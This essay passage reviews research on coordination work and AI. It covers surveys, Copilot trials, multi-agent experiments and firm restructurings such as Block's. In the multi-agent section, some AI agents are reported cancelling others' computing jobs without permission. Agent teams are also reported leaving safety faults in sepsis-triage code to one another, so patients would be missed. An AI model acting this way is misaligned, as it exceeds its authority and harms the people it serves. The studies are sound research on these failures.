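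Estimates of working time depend heavily on how activities are defined. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects studies of how much time developers spend coding. The share is 11 to 16 per cent when researchers count only writing code, but more than 60 per cent when they include debugging and tidying up existing code. Estimates of coordination time can vary as much, since the boundary of coordination is much less clear.

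Self-reporting seems to matter less, at least for developers. The survey of the global firm and the monitoring study both put developers' coordination time at about a quarter of the week, although only the monitoring study included email.

The companies' commercial interests do not explain the pattern very well. Asana and Atlassian both sell software for teams, yet one's figure is four times the other's. The 41 per cent from In Parallel almost matches the academic figure for a whole software firm. A company's interest probably has more effect on which activities it counts and which number it puts in the headline than on how honestly people answer.

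### Scoring occupations from task databases

Surveys of a few hundred people cannot cover hundreds of occupations, so some researchers instead use O*NET, the American government's database of the tasks that make up each job. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used it to estimate the share of working time in each job spent on each of 12,495 tasks. O*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes, so they assumed that all tasks in a job take equally long. They had a language model label each task as manual, cognitive or interpersonal, and as routine or non-routine.

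The assumption that every occasion takes the same time could distort any score for coordination. Suppose a financial analyst answers colleagues' questions three times a day and builds a financial model twice a week. The method counts 780 occasions a year against 104 and gives the questions 88 per cent of her time. If a question takes five minutes and a session on the model takes four hours, the true share is about 14 per cent. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare, long stretches of concentrated work, and they tested other durations. Their interpersonal category also includes work with patients and customers, so it is not a measure of coordination.

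*The Distillation of Work* (2026), by Seampoint, a consultancy that advises companies on where to use AI, scores coordination directly. It sorts 18,898 tasks in 848 jobs into core work, which defines the role, and coordination work, which it treats as administrative overhead common to nearly all jobs. Whatcott (2026), in *The Backstory Behind "The Distillation of Work"*, writes that the team thought the standard databases left out most meetings, status updates and email. So the team added thousands of coordination tasks, reclassified others and calculated a coordination share for each occupation, ranging from 5 to 75 per cent.

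Seampoint did not observe people at work to get these numbers. Whatcott added the tasks because Microsoft and Asana had reported that 58 to 60 per cent of work time went to coordination, but Microsoft's figure is a share of time spent in its own programs. The scores are therefore not independent evidence for a figure near 60 per cent, because belief in that figure helped produce them.

The individual scores are not very stable either. An invented doctor in the white paper spends 47 per cent of her time on coordination. *What Anthropic's Deployment Data Reveals* (Whatcott, 2026) puts clinical decisions at roughly 40 per cent of physicians' time and the rest on notes, referrals, insurance approvals and messages to patients, which makes coordination about 60 per cent. The one-person test would give a figure lower than both, because a doctor who treated every patient alone would still write to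 them and keep notes for their next visit. Financial analysts, at 26 per cent, are closer to the measurements of developers.

The ranking of occupations may still be useful. A project coordinator plausibly has several times the coordination work of a laboratory technician, a difference that an average for all office workers would hide. But the scores are one consultancy's judgement, and any forecast of job losses that uses them depends on that judgement.

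### Whether coordination is pointless

The anthropologist David Graeber argued in an essay in 2013 and a book in 2018 that many people have jobs so pointless that they cannot justify them even to themselves. He called these "bullshit jobs" and thought they were spreading quickly in finance, law, management and administration. His main evidence was a YouGov poll in which 37 per cent of British workers said that their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world. In a Dutch survey, the figure was 40 per cent.

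Graeber then stretched these figures in two ways. He cited a survey in which American office workers spent 46 per cent of their time on email, administration, needless interruptions and wasteful meetings, and counted all of that time as pointless too. He also added useful jobs that exist only to support pointless ones, such as cleaning an office where nobody does anything worthwhile. He reckoned that if 37 per cent of jobs were pointless and 37 per cent of the rest supported them, slightly over half of all work was pointless, though those figures give a total of 60 per cent.

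Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021), in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'*, tested Graeber's theory, which predicted a high and rising share of useless jobs, on the European Working Conditions Surveys, which used home interviews with employees in 2005, 2010 and 2015. They counted a job as useless if the employee "rarely" or "never" felt they were doing useful work. In 2015 this was 4.8 per cent of nearly 30,000 employees in the EU, down from about 7 per cent in 2005.

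Graeber was also mostly wrong about who feels useless. The share who felt useless was 2.1 per cent among managers and professionals, 4.8 per cent among clerks, 9.7 per cent among refuse collectors and similar workers, and 15.2 per cent among labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport. Soffia and colleagues think bad management and a lack of chances to use one's skills explain the feeling better than the nature of the work does.

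This measure sets a low bar, because it counts a job as useful if the worker "sometimes" feels useful. YouGov set a very high bar, because respondents had to believe that their jobs mattered to the world. The true number of people who doubt the point of their work is probably somewhere in between. But the difference in wording cannot easily explain why labourers were seven times as likely as managers to feel useless.

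Even a perfect survey of whether people feel useful at work would not measure coordination. Managers do more coordination than almost anybody, and very few of them feel useless. Labourers feel useless most often, though they mostly do core work, such as digging a trench, that would remain even if one person did the whole job. An assistant who finds an hour when seven people are free is right to say her work is useful, but that work would disappear if one person took over the work of all seven.

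Some coordination work is also pointless before AI replaces anyone. One of Hammer's insurers, for example, filed regional reports that it never read. The small number of people who feel useless therefore doesn't show that AI might erase only a little coordination. Graeber's much higher figure, even if it had been right, would not have predicted how much would go either.

### A range for communication, and what it limits

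A defensible estimate is that office workers as a whole spend between a quarter and a half of their working time communicating. Specialists such as developers are near the bottom of that range or below it. Managers are near the top, and senior managers may be above it.

That share is a rough upper limit on coordination, because a good deal of communication would still be necessary if nobody had colleagues. Sales staff would still talk to customers, lawyers to clients and buyers to suppliers. Some meetings between colleagues also include core work, such as choosing the price of the desks, that one person working alone would still have to do.

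Coordination could still exceed this ceiling, because people also coordinate by writing reports and slides for colleagues in Word and PowerPoint. If all the PowerPoint time and half the Word time in Microsoft's logs served colleagues, coordination's share of the logged time could be up to 13 percentage points higher. It would exceed the ceiling if this addition were larger than the share of time people spend communicating with outsiders and thinking aloud together, which the ceiling includes although it isn't coordination. Microsoft's breakdown doesn't separate email to customers from email to colleagues, so we can't tell from it whether that is the case.

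The range has other weak points. The best studies cover software companies, which may hold fewer meetings than a bank or a ministry. Several of the figures count only meetings, so adding email would raise them. But people also answer email during meetings, so a total that counts the same hour under both would be too high. Much of the data was collected before companies began giving long tasks to AI agents.

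A ceiling on coordination is also not an estimate of how much would disappear. If coordination took 25 to 50 per cent of working time in the firm of 100 workers, halving the core work would erase between 0 and 25 coordination jobs, even without counting links between pairs of people. Managers surveyed by In Parallel thought that an AI assistant with access to their company's shared records would save them 4.4 of their 16.5 hours a week. All of that saving would come from automating coordination, because they would still have the same colleagues to coordinate with.

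## Controlled experiments on AI and coordination

### An AI assistant at 66 firms

Office workers who get an AI assistant usually keep all their colleagues. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a randomised trial of this situation, which Microsoft ran between September 2023 and October 2024. Each of the 66 firms could buy at most 300 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that summarises email, drafts documents and takes notes in video meetings, so the firms allocated some licences by lottery. Half of the 7,137 workers in the study received a licence for six months. Microsoft's software recorded what all the workers did, but not what they wrote.

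In the November 2025 version of the paper, the workers who used Copilot, about 80 per cent of those with a licence, spent two hours less on email each week in the second half of the trial. The trial detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks that people did.

An earlier version, from May 2025, estimated that regular users saved 3.6 hours. The figures differ largely because the two versions define users differently. Workers with a Copilot licence saved 1.3 hours on average, including those who never opened it. The May version attributed all of that saving to people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, which assumes lighter users saved nothing. The November version spreads the saving over a larger group, so its figure is safer.

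Even two hours may be too high. In the May version, an email session continued until a worker had gone 15 minutes without opening another message, so short spells of other work counted as email. Copilot users bunched their email into fewer sessions, which shortens the recorded time even if they read and write as much as before. The companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), timed only the reading of messages, at 56 of the firms. People who used the tool at least once a week saved 31 minutes out of about 2.8 hours. That leaves out time spent writing replies, so the true saving is probably between half an hour and two hours a week.

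The table gives the average effect of having a licence, from the May version.

| Per week | Before the trial | Change with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Email sessions | 11.7 hours | 1.3 hours less |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | None detected |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | None detected |
| Recurring Teams meetings | 2.3 hours | None detected |
| Documents completed as main editor | 0.8 | None detected |

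People replied to as many conversations as before but spent less time on them. This is an almost pure example of automating coordination, because every message still had a sender and a recipient who needed it.

Time in meetings barely changed, although workers used Copilot in Teams more than in any other program. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an average fall of even one minute a week. In the companion paper, summarising meetings was the most likely use of Copilot, and people with a licence were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, with about one extra late arrival every 20 weeks. Meeting time rose significantly at some firms and fell at as many others.

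Dillon and colleagues favour the explanation that workers first changed what they could change alone. A worker can reorganise her own inbox, but shortening a meeting requires everybody's agreement. The researchers also considered whether summaries might make meetings more useful, so that people move more work into them and use up the time saved. That should have changed the types of meeting, but they hardly changed.

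They tested this by comparing workers who had many licensed colleagues with workers who had few, and found no significant difference. But this was a weak test of what happens when a whole team adopts the tool, because the median worker had only one close colleague with a licence. Even in the half of the sample with more licensed colleagues, only 37 per cent of close colleagues had one.

Microsoft sells Copilot and employs most of the researchers, which makes the lack of any effect on meetings more believable. The size of the email saving is a poor guide to the effect of late-2026 tools, because Copilot in 2024 drafted and summarised on request, whereas current agents can carry out tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

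### Why a trial of individuals misses erased coordination

In the formula for the firm of 100 workers, C = k × L^b, the Copilot trial lowered k slightly but did not change L, the number of core workers. The trial therefore can't be used to estimate b, which determines how much coordination falls when there are fewer core workers.

The lottery also created a subtler problem, because Copilot could reduce the work of employees without a licence. Suppose a sales manager with a licence starts asking Copilot for figures that she used to request from an analyst without one. The analyst's workload falls, but he belongs to the comparison group, so the trial underestimates Copilot's effect.

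The two kinds of study could have given very different results at the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, where 19 people handled an application. A trial like Microsoft's would have given some of them an assistant and would probably have found that they read their messages faster. The firm's actual gain came from giving the whole application to one case manager. To measure such a gain experimentally, a company with 40 offices could redesign the process in 20 chosen at random and count every paid hour per application in all 40, including the hours of people who had left or moved to other work.

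### One person with AI against two without

An experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, came closer to testing whether AI can replace a colleague. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) asked 776 of the company's professionals to develop product ideas in a one-day workshop. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Some of the individuals and some of the pairs had an AI tool. Experts then graded the proposals.

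Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals without AI, enough to move a median proposal to about the 59th percentile. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than the same baseline, or about the 64th percentile, so one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI scored hardly better on average than individuals with AI, though they produced more of the very best proposals.

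Without AI, researchers in the experiment tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced more balanced proposals. The tool apparently took the colleague's place by supplying some of the knowledge that people otherwise get from another department. Exchanging that knowledge is one of the main reasons for holding a meeting.

But the workshop ended with a proposal. To launch a product, someone has to test the formula, find a budget and book factory time, all of which need the agreement of the people who control them. A researcher who writes a good commercial plan alone still needs the commercial department to carry it out, which may be harder if nobody there helped write it. In the furniture company, an analyst with AI could explain the weak sales in the north without asking the northern team, but that team would still have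 to sell the desks at the new price. The experiment is good evidence that AI can replace a colleague's contribution to a draft, but it did not test whether AI can remove the need for that colleague to agree to the plan.

### Teams made only of AI agents

Researchers can have two AI agents do a job and then have nine do the same job, a comparison they can seldom make with a company's employees. They can also see how much coordination remains when no people are involved.

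The best-known result is that teams of agents fail on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, which Imas and colleagues quote as evidence that AI is poor at coordination. The figures come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which had six experts study seven systems for building such teams. The paper first appeared in March 2025, so the models are at least 21 months old. The failure rates also reflect problems other than coordination, because a single agent fails at many tasks too. Cemri and colleagues traced some failures to agents misunderstanding each other, but others to badly designed systems or a lack of checking at the end. Their finding that teams often did little better than single agents is more informative.

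A fairer comparison gives the single agent the same tools, instructions and amount of computation as the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 260 configurations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team under a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than one agent. On web browsing, the best team did 9.2 per cent better. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse.

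The fixed computing budget helps explain the losses, because every message between agents leaves less computing for the task. Each message also compresses what the sender knows, so the recipient works from a summary. Kim and colleagues call this a "coordination tax". Errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked independently, but only 4.4-fold in teams where a coordinator checked results before combining them.

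They also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could already do more than 45 per cent of a task. If that holds for newer models, the case for dividing work among agents weakens as AI improves, because one agent can handle more tasks alone. The threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explains about 37 per cent of the variation in performance.

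### How coordination grows with the size of an AI team

General Reasoning, an AI company, trained a model specifically to work in teams. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), an agent acting as chief executive hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same model, and they share files and a message board. On long tasks such as building software, coordination took 12 per cent of the team's working time with one specialist and 30 per cent with eight.

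These figures allow a rough estimate of b. If all the agents worked equal hours, a team of two would spend 0.24 of one agent's time on coordination and 1.76 on core work. A team of nine would spend 2.7 and 6.3. Coordination rises about elevenfold while core work rises about three and a half times, so b is about 1.9, close to its value when coordination depends on pairs of workers.

The estimate avoids one weakness of comparing companies, which is that small companies also have fewer customers and products. The AI teams did similar tasks whatever their size. But it should not be applied to large organisations. Zarov and colleagues found that coordination followed the pattern of a hierarchy, in which the share of time it takes in a team of n agents is:

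2c(n − 1)/n

Here c is the share of an agent's time that one link takes. In a hierarchy, a team of two spends a share c of its time on coordination, a team of nine spends 1.78c, and no team spends more than 2c. So in a big hierarchy, total coordination time rises almost in proportion to headcount, and b is close to 1. If all n agents talked to each other, the share would be c(n − 1). With c at 12 per cent, nine agents would spend 96 per cent of their time coordinating.

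Some of this coordination was useful. Teams that coordinated very little or a great deal scored below average. The best-scoring large teams spent 15 to 20 per cent of their time coordinating.

During training, the teams also began to resemble companies. In software projects, lead roles rose from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent of hires. The share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. The teams that did well had something like managers and inspectors, even though every agent had the same underlying abilities and the reward depended only on the team's result.

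Extra agents added less and less. Teams with eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as teams with one. Part of the shortfall from an eightfold increase may arise because every team also had a chief executive agent that could write code. Lines of code are also a crude measure of output. On proof-writing problems in mathematics, a team with eight specialists scored 39.0 per cent, compared with 23.8 per cent for a single agent. But across 12 benchmarks, a single agent that could generate as much text as the whole team recovered about four-fifths of the team's advantage. The team's main benefit was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

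Other tests had similar results. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building a web application used the least computing per agent in a team of about eight, and the amount rose in larger teams. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 100 agents did better in several medium-sized teams than as one big team or as 100 separate workers.

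Much larger teams can still be worth having when time is short. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, tested a system without a central coordinator. Agents had six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch, and they chose their own tasks and announced them to the others.

| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
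| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

Pandoc, a document converter, is one of the five programs. Increasing the number of agents from 128 to 1,024 raised its score by about four points. The system had no managers, so the agents did the coordination themselves. With 128 agents, some had begun to choose reviewers by experience and to agree on standard procedures for merging work. With 1,024, several specialised in integrating other agents' contributions.

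Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. But Imas and colleagues cite Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. He gives most of the credit to single agents that can work on a problem for longer.

### When no agent is responsible for the result

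In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with nine copies of the same model. In one test, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch 27 of them to meet the first target, which would cost an average of at least $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit.

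In the team, a project manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the two weaker models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, the researchers had an AI model read every agent's transcript. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that patients would die. Teams that did notice were less likely to fix the problem, because an agent would treat it as part of someone else's work. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for differences in testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap to 4 points.

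The most reliable way to close the gap was to have the project manager write down what the whole program had to achieve for safety and to make one coder responsible for achieving it, with authority to change anybody's code. Giving the agents a group chat did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having them review each other's work, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

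The pattern was weaker in another test, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview, which had coordinated worst on the other task, did best on this one, with a gap of 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Testing, noticing and fixing explained the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7. The study covered only Anthropic's models.

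The lesson for an office is that adding checks does not ensure that anybody is responsible for the whole task. In the sales report, a reviewer might confirm every total while nobody asks whether the desks are priced correctly. A company that replaced its seven people with seven agents, one for each old job, could have the same problem.

### Separate agents for people who share something

The agents in the sepsis test had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different person, as when researchers share a computing budget. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a single agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one per person. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, one of five models.

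| What people shared | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each, able to send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of jobs completed, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code to a project | Value of changes merged, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 83–85% | 70–71% |

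In the fourth setting, groups of people ordered food or booked a trip through their agents, and one person made a special request. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes differed between settings. With the shared computing budget, agents more often did nothing as teams grew. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that took any action fell from 82 per cent in teams of four to 25 per cent in teams of sixteen. Some models also cancelled or cut back others' computing jobs without permission several times in each run.

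Group orders failed partly because of timing. The special request had almost always gone to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent checked out before seeing it. When the researchers reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when they reran the same orders without the block.

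The clinic scenarios are the clearest test of how dividing information affects performance. In half of them, a patient gave all the facts in one call, and in the rest the facts arrived in pieces over several calls. With GPT-5.6-sol, the team scored 4 points below the single agent when the facts came together and 36 points below when they came in pieces. Both halves used the same kinds of requests and calendar, so scattering the information accounts for most of the difference.

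Opus 5's teams, by contrast, trailed the single agent by 12 points even when the facts came together. In 80 per cent of the cases with scattered facts where its team missed a patient, one agent had all the facts showing urgency by the end, but the patient still got no appointment. Clearer instructions fixed most of the problem. When the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on facts that came from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, the team's success rate rose to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84.

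### Which problems come with dividing work

Tests of AI agents give some reason to doubt that most coordination work would vanish if the workers were machines. Such work might seem to exist because people forget things, get tired, protect their careers and sometimes dislike each other. But copies of one model have the same abilities and no careers, and their teams still lost information between members, left problems for each other to handle and produced their own managers and reviewers.

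The evidence is weaker than it looks because language models learned from human writing, including a great deal about how employees behave. An agent that ignores a fault in somebody else's code may be imitating people. It may also be following its instructions closely, as its developers trained it to do, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible. Some other failures came from how the software worked, such as the unread messages in the group orders, a problem that a simple check much reduced. Future models may therefore coordinate far better.

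Training and better software cannot remove every difficulty, however. If two agents hold different facts, one has to tell the other before either can act on both. If several agents could fix the same fault, there must be a way to decide which one will. Dividing the work creates these needs, though good design can make them easy to meet. A single agent that holds all the facts has neither need, which is the one-person test applied to machines.

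If the furniture company gave each of its seven jobs to a separate agent, the agents would therefore still exchange requests and reviews, and the company would pay for computing power instead of wages to handle them.

The Avalon-M1 results suggest that a company might divide work among agents to finish it faster, but an hour's delay matters little for a monthly sales report. Separate ownership is a stronger reason, since the furniture company and its timber supplier will not share an agent with access to both companies' accounts. The results from *Worse Together* apply most directly to dealings between separate companies like these.

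## What happened to managers and teams in firms that adopted AI

Experimenters choose who gets an AI tool and keep most other things the same. Companies may buy AI tools in the same year that they cut costs or change their chief executive, so it is hard to tell which effects came from the AI.

Suppose the furniture company has 24 sales staff under three managers. Each manager supervises eight people and gives each of them five hours a week. The company dismisses one manager, and the other two take twelve people each. In a 40-hour week, each manager now has 3 hours 20 minutes per person.

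Several things may have happened to the dismissed manager's 40 hours of weekly work. Staff may put their questions to an AI system instead of to her, which erases coordination. AI may write her status reports, which automates it. Or the two remaining managers may work longer hours, which only moves the coordination to them. If each works 48 hours a week instead of 40, they have taken on 16 of her hours, and the other 24 have been erased, automated or left undone.

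The organisation chart looks the same in every case, even if the company only wanted to save a salary. Cost cutting explains why a company removed a job but not what happened to the work, so it is compatible with any of these outcomes.

### Layers and managers in public companies

In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) used online résumés to estimate the number of layers in more than 3,100 American public companies. Their method ranks senior analysts above analysts if many analysts at a company become senior analysts and few move the other way. It puts jobs in the same layer if people often move between them in both directions. The average company had ten layers, and hierarchies became flatter between 2016 and 2023.

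Ewens and Giroud measured AI adoption by the share of a company's job adverts that asked for AI skills. Companies in this part of the study typically had about 11 layers, and the number fell as that share rose. For a typical company, a one-percentage-point rise in the share went with a loss of less than a tenth of a layer, and a ten-point rise went with a loss of about two-thirds of a layer. The margin of error for the ten-point rise runs from a loss of about 1.3 layers to a tiny gain.

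Ewens and Giroud call these tests underpowered because few companies changed their number of layers much during the period. The results pointed the same way for all four measures of AI adoption, but every measure came from job adverts, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence.

The measure also detects companies that hire people to build AI systems. A company that gave every employee an AI assistant but hired no AI specialists would count as a non-adopter. Because the résumé data end in 2023, the study mostly covers machine-learning systems that predate today's assistants and agents.

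Ewens and Giroud compared each company with itself over time and removed changes common to all companies in a given year. That rules out permanent differences between companies and a general fashion for flat structures, but not something that hit a company just as it began hiring AI specialists, such as a new competitor. A newer version of the paper makes that possibility more serious, because it finds that companies facing greater threats in their product markets also had flatter hierarchies. It covers 18.1 million employees at 3,454 companies and puts the average at six layers instead of ten. The newer version still finds the link with AI, but the lower average shows how much the count depends on the data and method.

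A company can also remove a layer of management and keep all its managers. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) counted people rather than layers at public companies outside the technology industry from 2010 to 2018. They measured AI adoption by the share of employees whose résumés showed AI skills, for example in a job title, a patent or a publication. The sample was 1,218 firms, according to Van Reenen (2022), who discussed the paper at a conference.

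They compared changes in that share with changes in seniority. An increase in AI staff one standard deviation larger went with these changes in the workforce:

| Level | Approximate share of employees | Change in the share, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior (anybody who does not manage others) | 70% | Up 1.6 points |
| Team leads and middle managers | 20% | Down 0.8 points |
| Department heads and executives | 11% | Down 0.7 points |

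In a company of 1,000 people, this is equivalent to moving about 16 jobs out of management over eight years. But the company need not have lost any managers. Babina and colleagues had found earlier that companies investing in AI increased their employment. If a company kept all 310 managers and hired 54 people without subordinates, the managers' share would fall from 31 to 29.4 per cent, which is the whole effect. Some of the new hires would be AI specialists, who count as junior unless they lead a team.

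Two of the paper's checks make the link with AI more credible. A company's hierarchy in 2010 did not predict how much it later invested in AI, so the result is not explained by flatter companies investing more. The estimates also barely changed when Babina and colleagues controlled for each company's size, research spending, location and similar characteristics. But neither check rules out other causes, such as a new chief executive who hires data scientists and cuts management in the same year. The companies that invested more in AI also shifted towards better-educated staff, who may need less supervision whether or not they use AI. The share of their employees with no college education fell by about 7 percentage points.

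The findings of both studies fit the theory that easier access to knowledge reduces the need for managers, but not all earlier technologies had that effect. Babina and colleagues cite research from 2014 in which information technology let workers and junior managers handle more problems themselves, while communication technology moved decisions up to headquarters. Current AI can do both, since the same system can answer a clerk's question and summarise the clerk's work for an executive. Results from before 2018 are therefore an uncertain guide to what companies are doing with AI now.

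### Start-ups built around AI

*AI-Native Firms*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares start-ups that built their business around AI with other start-ups of about the same age in the same industry. The AI start-ups were 25 per cent smaller. The shares of managers and entry-level workers in their staff were each about 15 per cent lower, and the share of engineers was 13 per cent higher. Investors valued the two groups about equally.

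These figures allow a rough estimate of b, the exponent that determines how fast coordination falls with the number of core workers. Suppose an ordinary start-up has 100 people, including 20 managers, and the equivalent AI start-up has 75, including about 13 managers. The AI start-up then has 36 per cent fewer managers and 22 per cent fewer core workers, which makes b about 1.8. If the ordinary start-up has 10 managers instead of 20, b is about 1.7.

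That is much higher than the 0.72 to 0.94 that Yang and colleagues reported for companies and federal agencies, but it fits their model of organisations that do not yet have departments. AI may do some of the managers' work in these start-ups, which would make b look too high. Founders who build a product around AI may want a small company for other reasons, or need fewer people to sell and support it. A valuation measures what investors expect a company to earn, so an equal valuation does not mean the smaller company already does as much work.

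### Open-source developers who got Copilot free

The strongest causal evidence comes from open-source software developers, most of whom have no manager. GitHub, the website where most of them work, launched its coding assistant Copilot to the public in June 2022. It charged most people $10 a month but gave free access to maintainers of the most popular projects. GitHub ranked the projects by a secret formula, and developers found out whether they qualified only when they applied.

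Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) used this cut-off as a natural experiment in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*. Developers just inside it were probably very similar to those just outside it, apart from the free access, and nobody could manipulate the ranking because they did not know its formula. The full data covers 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024.

GitHub records what developers do on the site, so Hoffmann and colleagues did not have to ask them how they spent their time. They counted uploading code, copying a project to take it in a new direction and submitting changes to other people's projects as coding. Project management covered three kinds of action:

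- opening, assigning, labelling and closing "issues", which are reports of bugs or requests for new features;
- setting up boards to plan a project;
- reviewing changes that other people had proposed.

On average, coding made up 44 per cent of developers' actions and project management 37 per cent.

Developers given free access to Copilot shifted towards coding. MIT Sloan reports that their project management activities fell by 24.9 per cent. These activities averaged 37 per cent of actions, so a fall of that size would bring them to about 28 per cent. The American Association for Physician Leadership reports that coding's share rose by 5 per cent. That is less than the fall in project management, so other activities on the site must have made up some of the difference.

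These are shares of actions, not hours, so adding a label to a bug report counts as much as reviewing a long piece of code. The share of project management could also fall without anybody doing less of it. If a developer carried out 37 project management actions both before and after getting Copilot, but her total number of actions rose from 100 to 133, her share would fall from 37 to 28 per cent. Since Copilot makes it easier to write code, part of the shift probably happened this way.

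Hoffmann and colleagues also found that developers worked more on their own and tried more new projects. They think developers with AI have less reason to wait for other people or argue with them. If so, AI removed some coordination work without anyone leaving.

But their study follows developers, not projects. If a maintainer stops answering bug reports, somebody else may or may not answer them. And when Copilot helps her write more changes to other people's projects, the maintainers of those projects have more to review. That review would be new coordination work, and it could fall on people outside the study. This matters more for current AI agents, which can write whole features, than for the 2022 version of Copilot, which suggested short pieces of code.

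The shift was similar for volunteers and for people working on behalf of an employer. But Hoffmann and colleagues did not observe any company's structure, so their suggestion that AI could flatten hierarchies goes beyond their data. Two of the five researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

### Block in 2026

Block, the American payments company that owns Square and Cash App, has made one of the boldest claims that AI can replace managers. In February 2026 it cut roughly 4,000 jobs, or about 40 per cent of its staff, according to the newsletter Savvy Monk. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, wrote that day that the company was not making the cuts "because we're in trouble". Block's gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was $2.87 billion, 24 per cent more than a year earlier.

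A few weeks later, Dorsey set out his reasoning in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, written with Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who sits on Block's board. They argue that large companies, like the Roman army, need layers of managers to pass information up and down because one leader can manage only three to eight people. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, designs and plans already exist as records that software can read. An AI system can turn those records into a constantly updated picture of the company, which Dorsey and Botha call a "world model", and give it to everybody.

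Their plan has three roles: specialists, "directly responsible individuals" and "player-coaches". The table shows who or what would take over a manager's work.

| What a manager did | What replaces it in the plan | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Found out what the team was doing and told others | The world model | AI does it |
| Settled priorities between teams | A directly responsible individual, who might take people from three teams for 90 days to work on one problem | Moves to another person |
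| Trained and developed staff | A player-coach, who also writes code or designs products | Moves to a person with other work |
| Decided which product to build next | A list of customer needs that the AI system could not meet | AI does much of it |
| Made ethical, unusual and very risky decisions | People who work close to customers | Still needs people |

Under the plan, therefore, AI automates some coordination, other people take on some of the rest, and little of it is erased. A player-coach who has eight people and spends half her week building software can give each of them 2.5 hours a week, compared with five from a full-time manager. That works only if the world model does half of the old job or the staff need less of a manager's time.

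Coordination at Block would fall simply because 4,000 people left. When a company shrinks from 10,000 people to 6,000, coordination proportional to headcount falls by 40 per cent, and the number of possible pairs of colleagues falls by 64 per cent. Block should therefore need fewer meetings even if its world model never works, and an executive who noticed the drop a year later could easily credit it to AI.

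Independent reporting supports only part of the company's account. Munis (2026) reported in Fortune that the essay came out weeks after the 40 per cent cut. Dorsey and Botha write that they "intend to replace what the hierarchy does", but that Block is in the early stages and parts of the new structure will probably break before they work. Their essay has no figures for how many managers left, or for how much time staff used to spend in meetings or spend now.

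Later coverage added more argument than evidence. Sequoia Capital's *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast page from Botha's own firm, presents the cuts as a way to rebuild the company around an AI "intelligence layer". In May 2026 Fortune reported that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had cut 14 per cent of its staff and replaced managers with player-coaches. Coinbase's changes show that the idea has spread, but they are not evidence that it works.

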